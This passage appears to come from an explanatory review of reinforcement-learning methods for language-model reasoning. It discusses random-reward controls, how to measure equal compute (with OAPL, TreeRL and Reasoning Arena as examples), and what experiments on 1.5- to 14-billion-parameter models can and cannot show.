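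A run with random rewards is therefore a useful control. In the figures above, correct rewards improved scores by only 7.7 points more than random rewards did. Researchers should also test new methods on recent problems and on more than one model family.

### Equal computation on which measure?

Two methods can use the same number of training steps, traces or generated tokens and still differ greatly in total compute. TreeRL roughly matched its baseline in generated tokens but trained on almost twice as many traces. *Reasoning Arena* generated fewer traces but used a very large judge. A method that trains on a teacher's solutions may take its user little compute if those solutions already exist, but generating them also took compute.

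How much OAPL saved on programming problems depends on whether the saving is measured in generated answers or in compute. OAPL used about a third as many generated answers as DeepCoder, but trained on some of them four times. A training pass on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating it, so generating a token and training on it four times takes 3.25 times as much compute as generating it and training on it once. If OAPL's second round had eight answers per problem, like its first, and all answers were the same length, OAPL reduced total compute by a factor of about 2.1 to 2.4 rather than 3.

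GPU hours capture more of the resources a method uses, but they depend on the hardware and on how well programmers optimized each method. They also usually leave out the trial runs used to choose settings. A fair comparison would report generated tokens, training passes, computation by outside models and elapsed time, and would measure accuracy at several compute budgets.

### What small models can show

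Most of these experiments use models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, because researchers can afford to train them several times and change one thing at a time. The results are useful for comparing methods at that scale, but a 2-point gain on a 7-billion-parameter model may disappear, or grow, on a much larger one. In Wu, Xuan and colleagues' two comparisons of 14-billion-parameter models, each trained version lost 23 problems, while one gained 8 and the other 16. The losses were much smaller than ProRL's, though the training recipes differed as well as the model sizes.

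These scores are also weak evidence about the state of AI. The strongest models of late 2026 can solve much harder problems than those in school competitions and MATH-500, and their developers have published little about how they trained them. A small model's failure after 256 attempts is no guide to what those models can do.

Even if each round of reinforcement learning only sharpened its starting model, this would not set a fixed limit on later models, because developers can train the next starting model on a trained model's best solutions or on solutions found by search. ProRL, for example, started from a model trained on text that DeepSeek-R1 had written after its own reinforcement learning.
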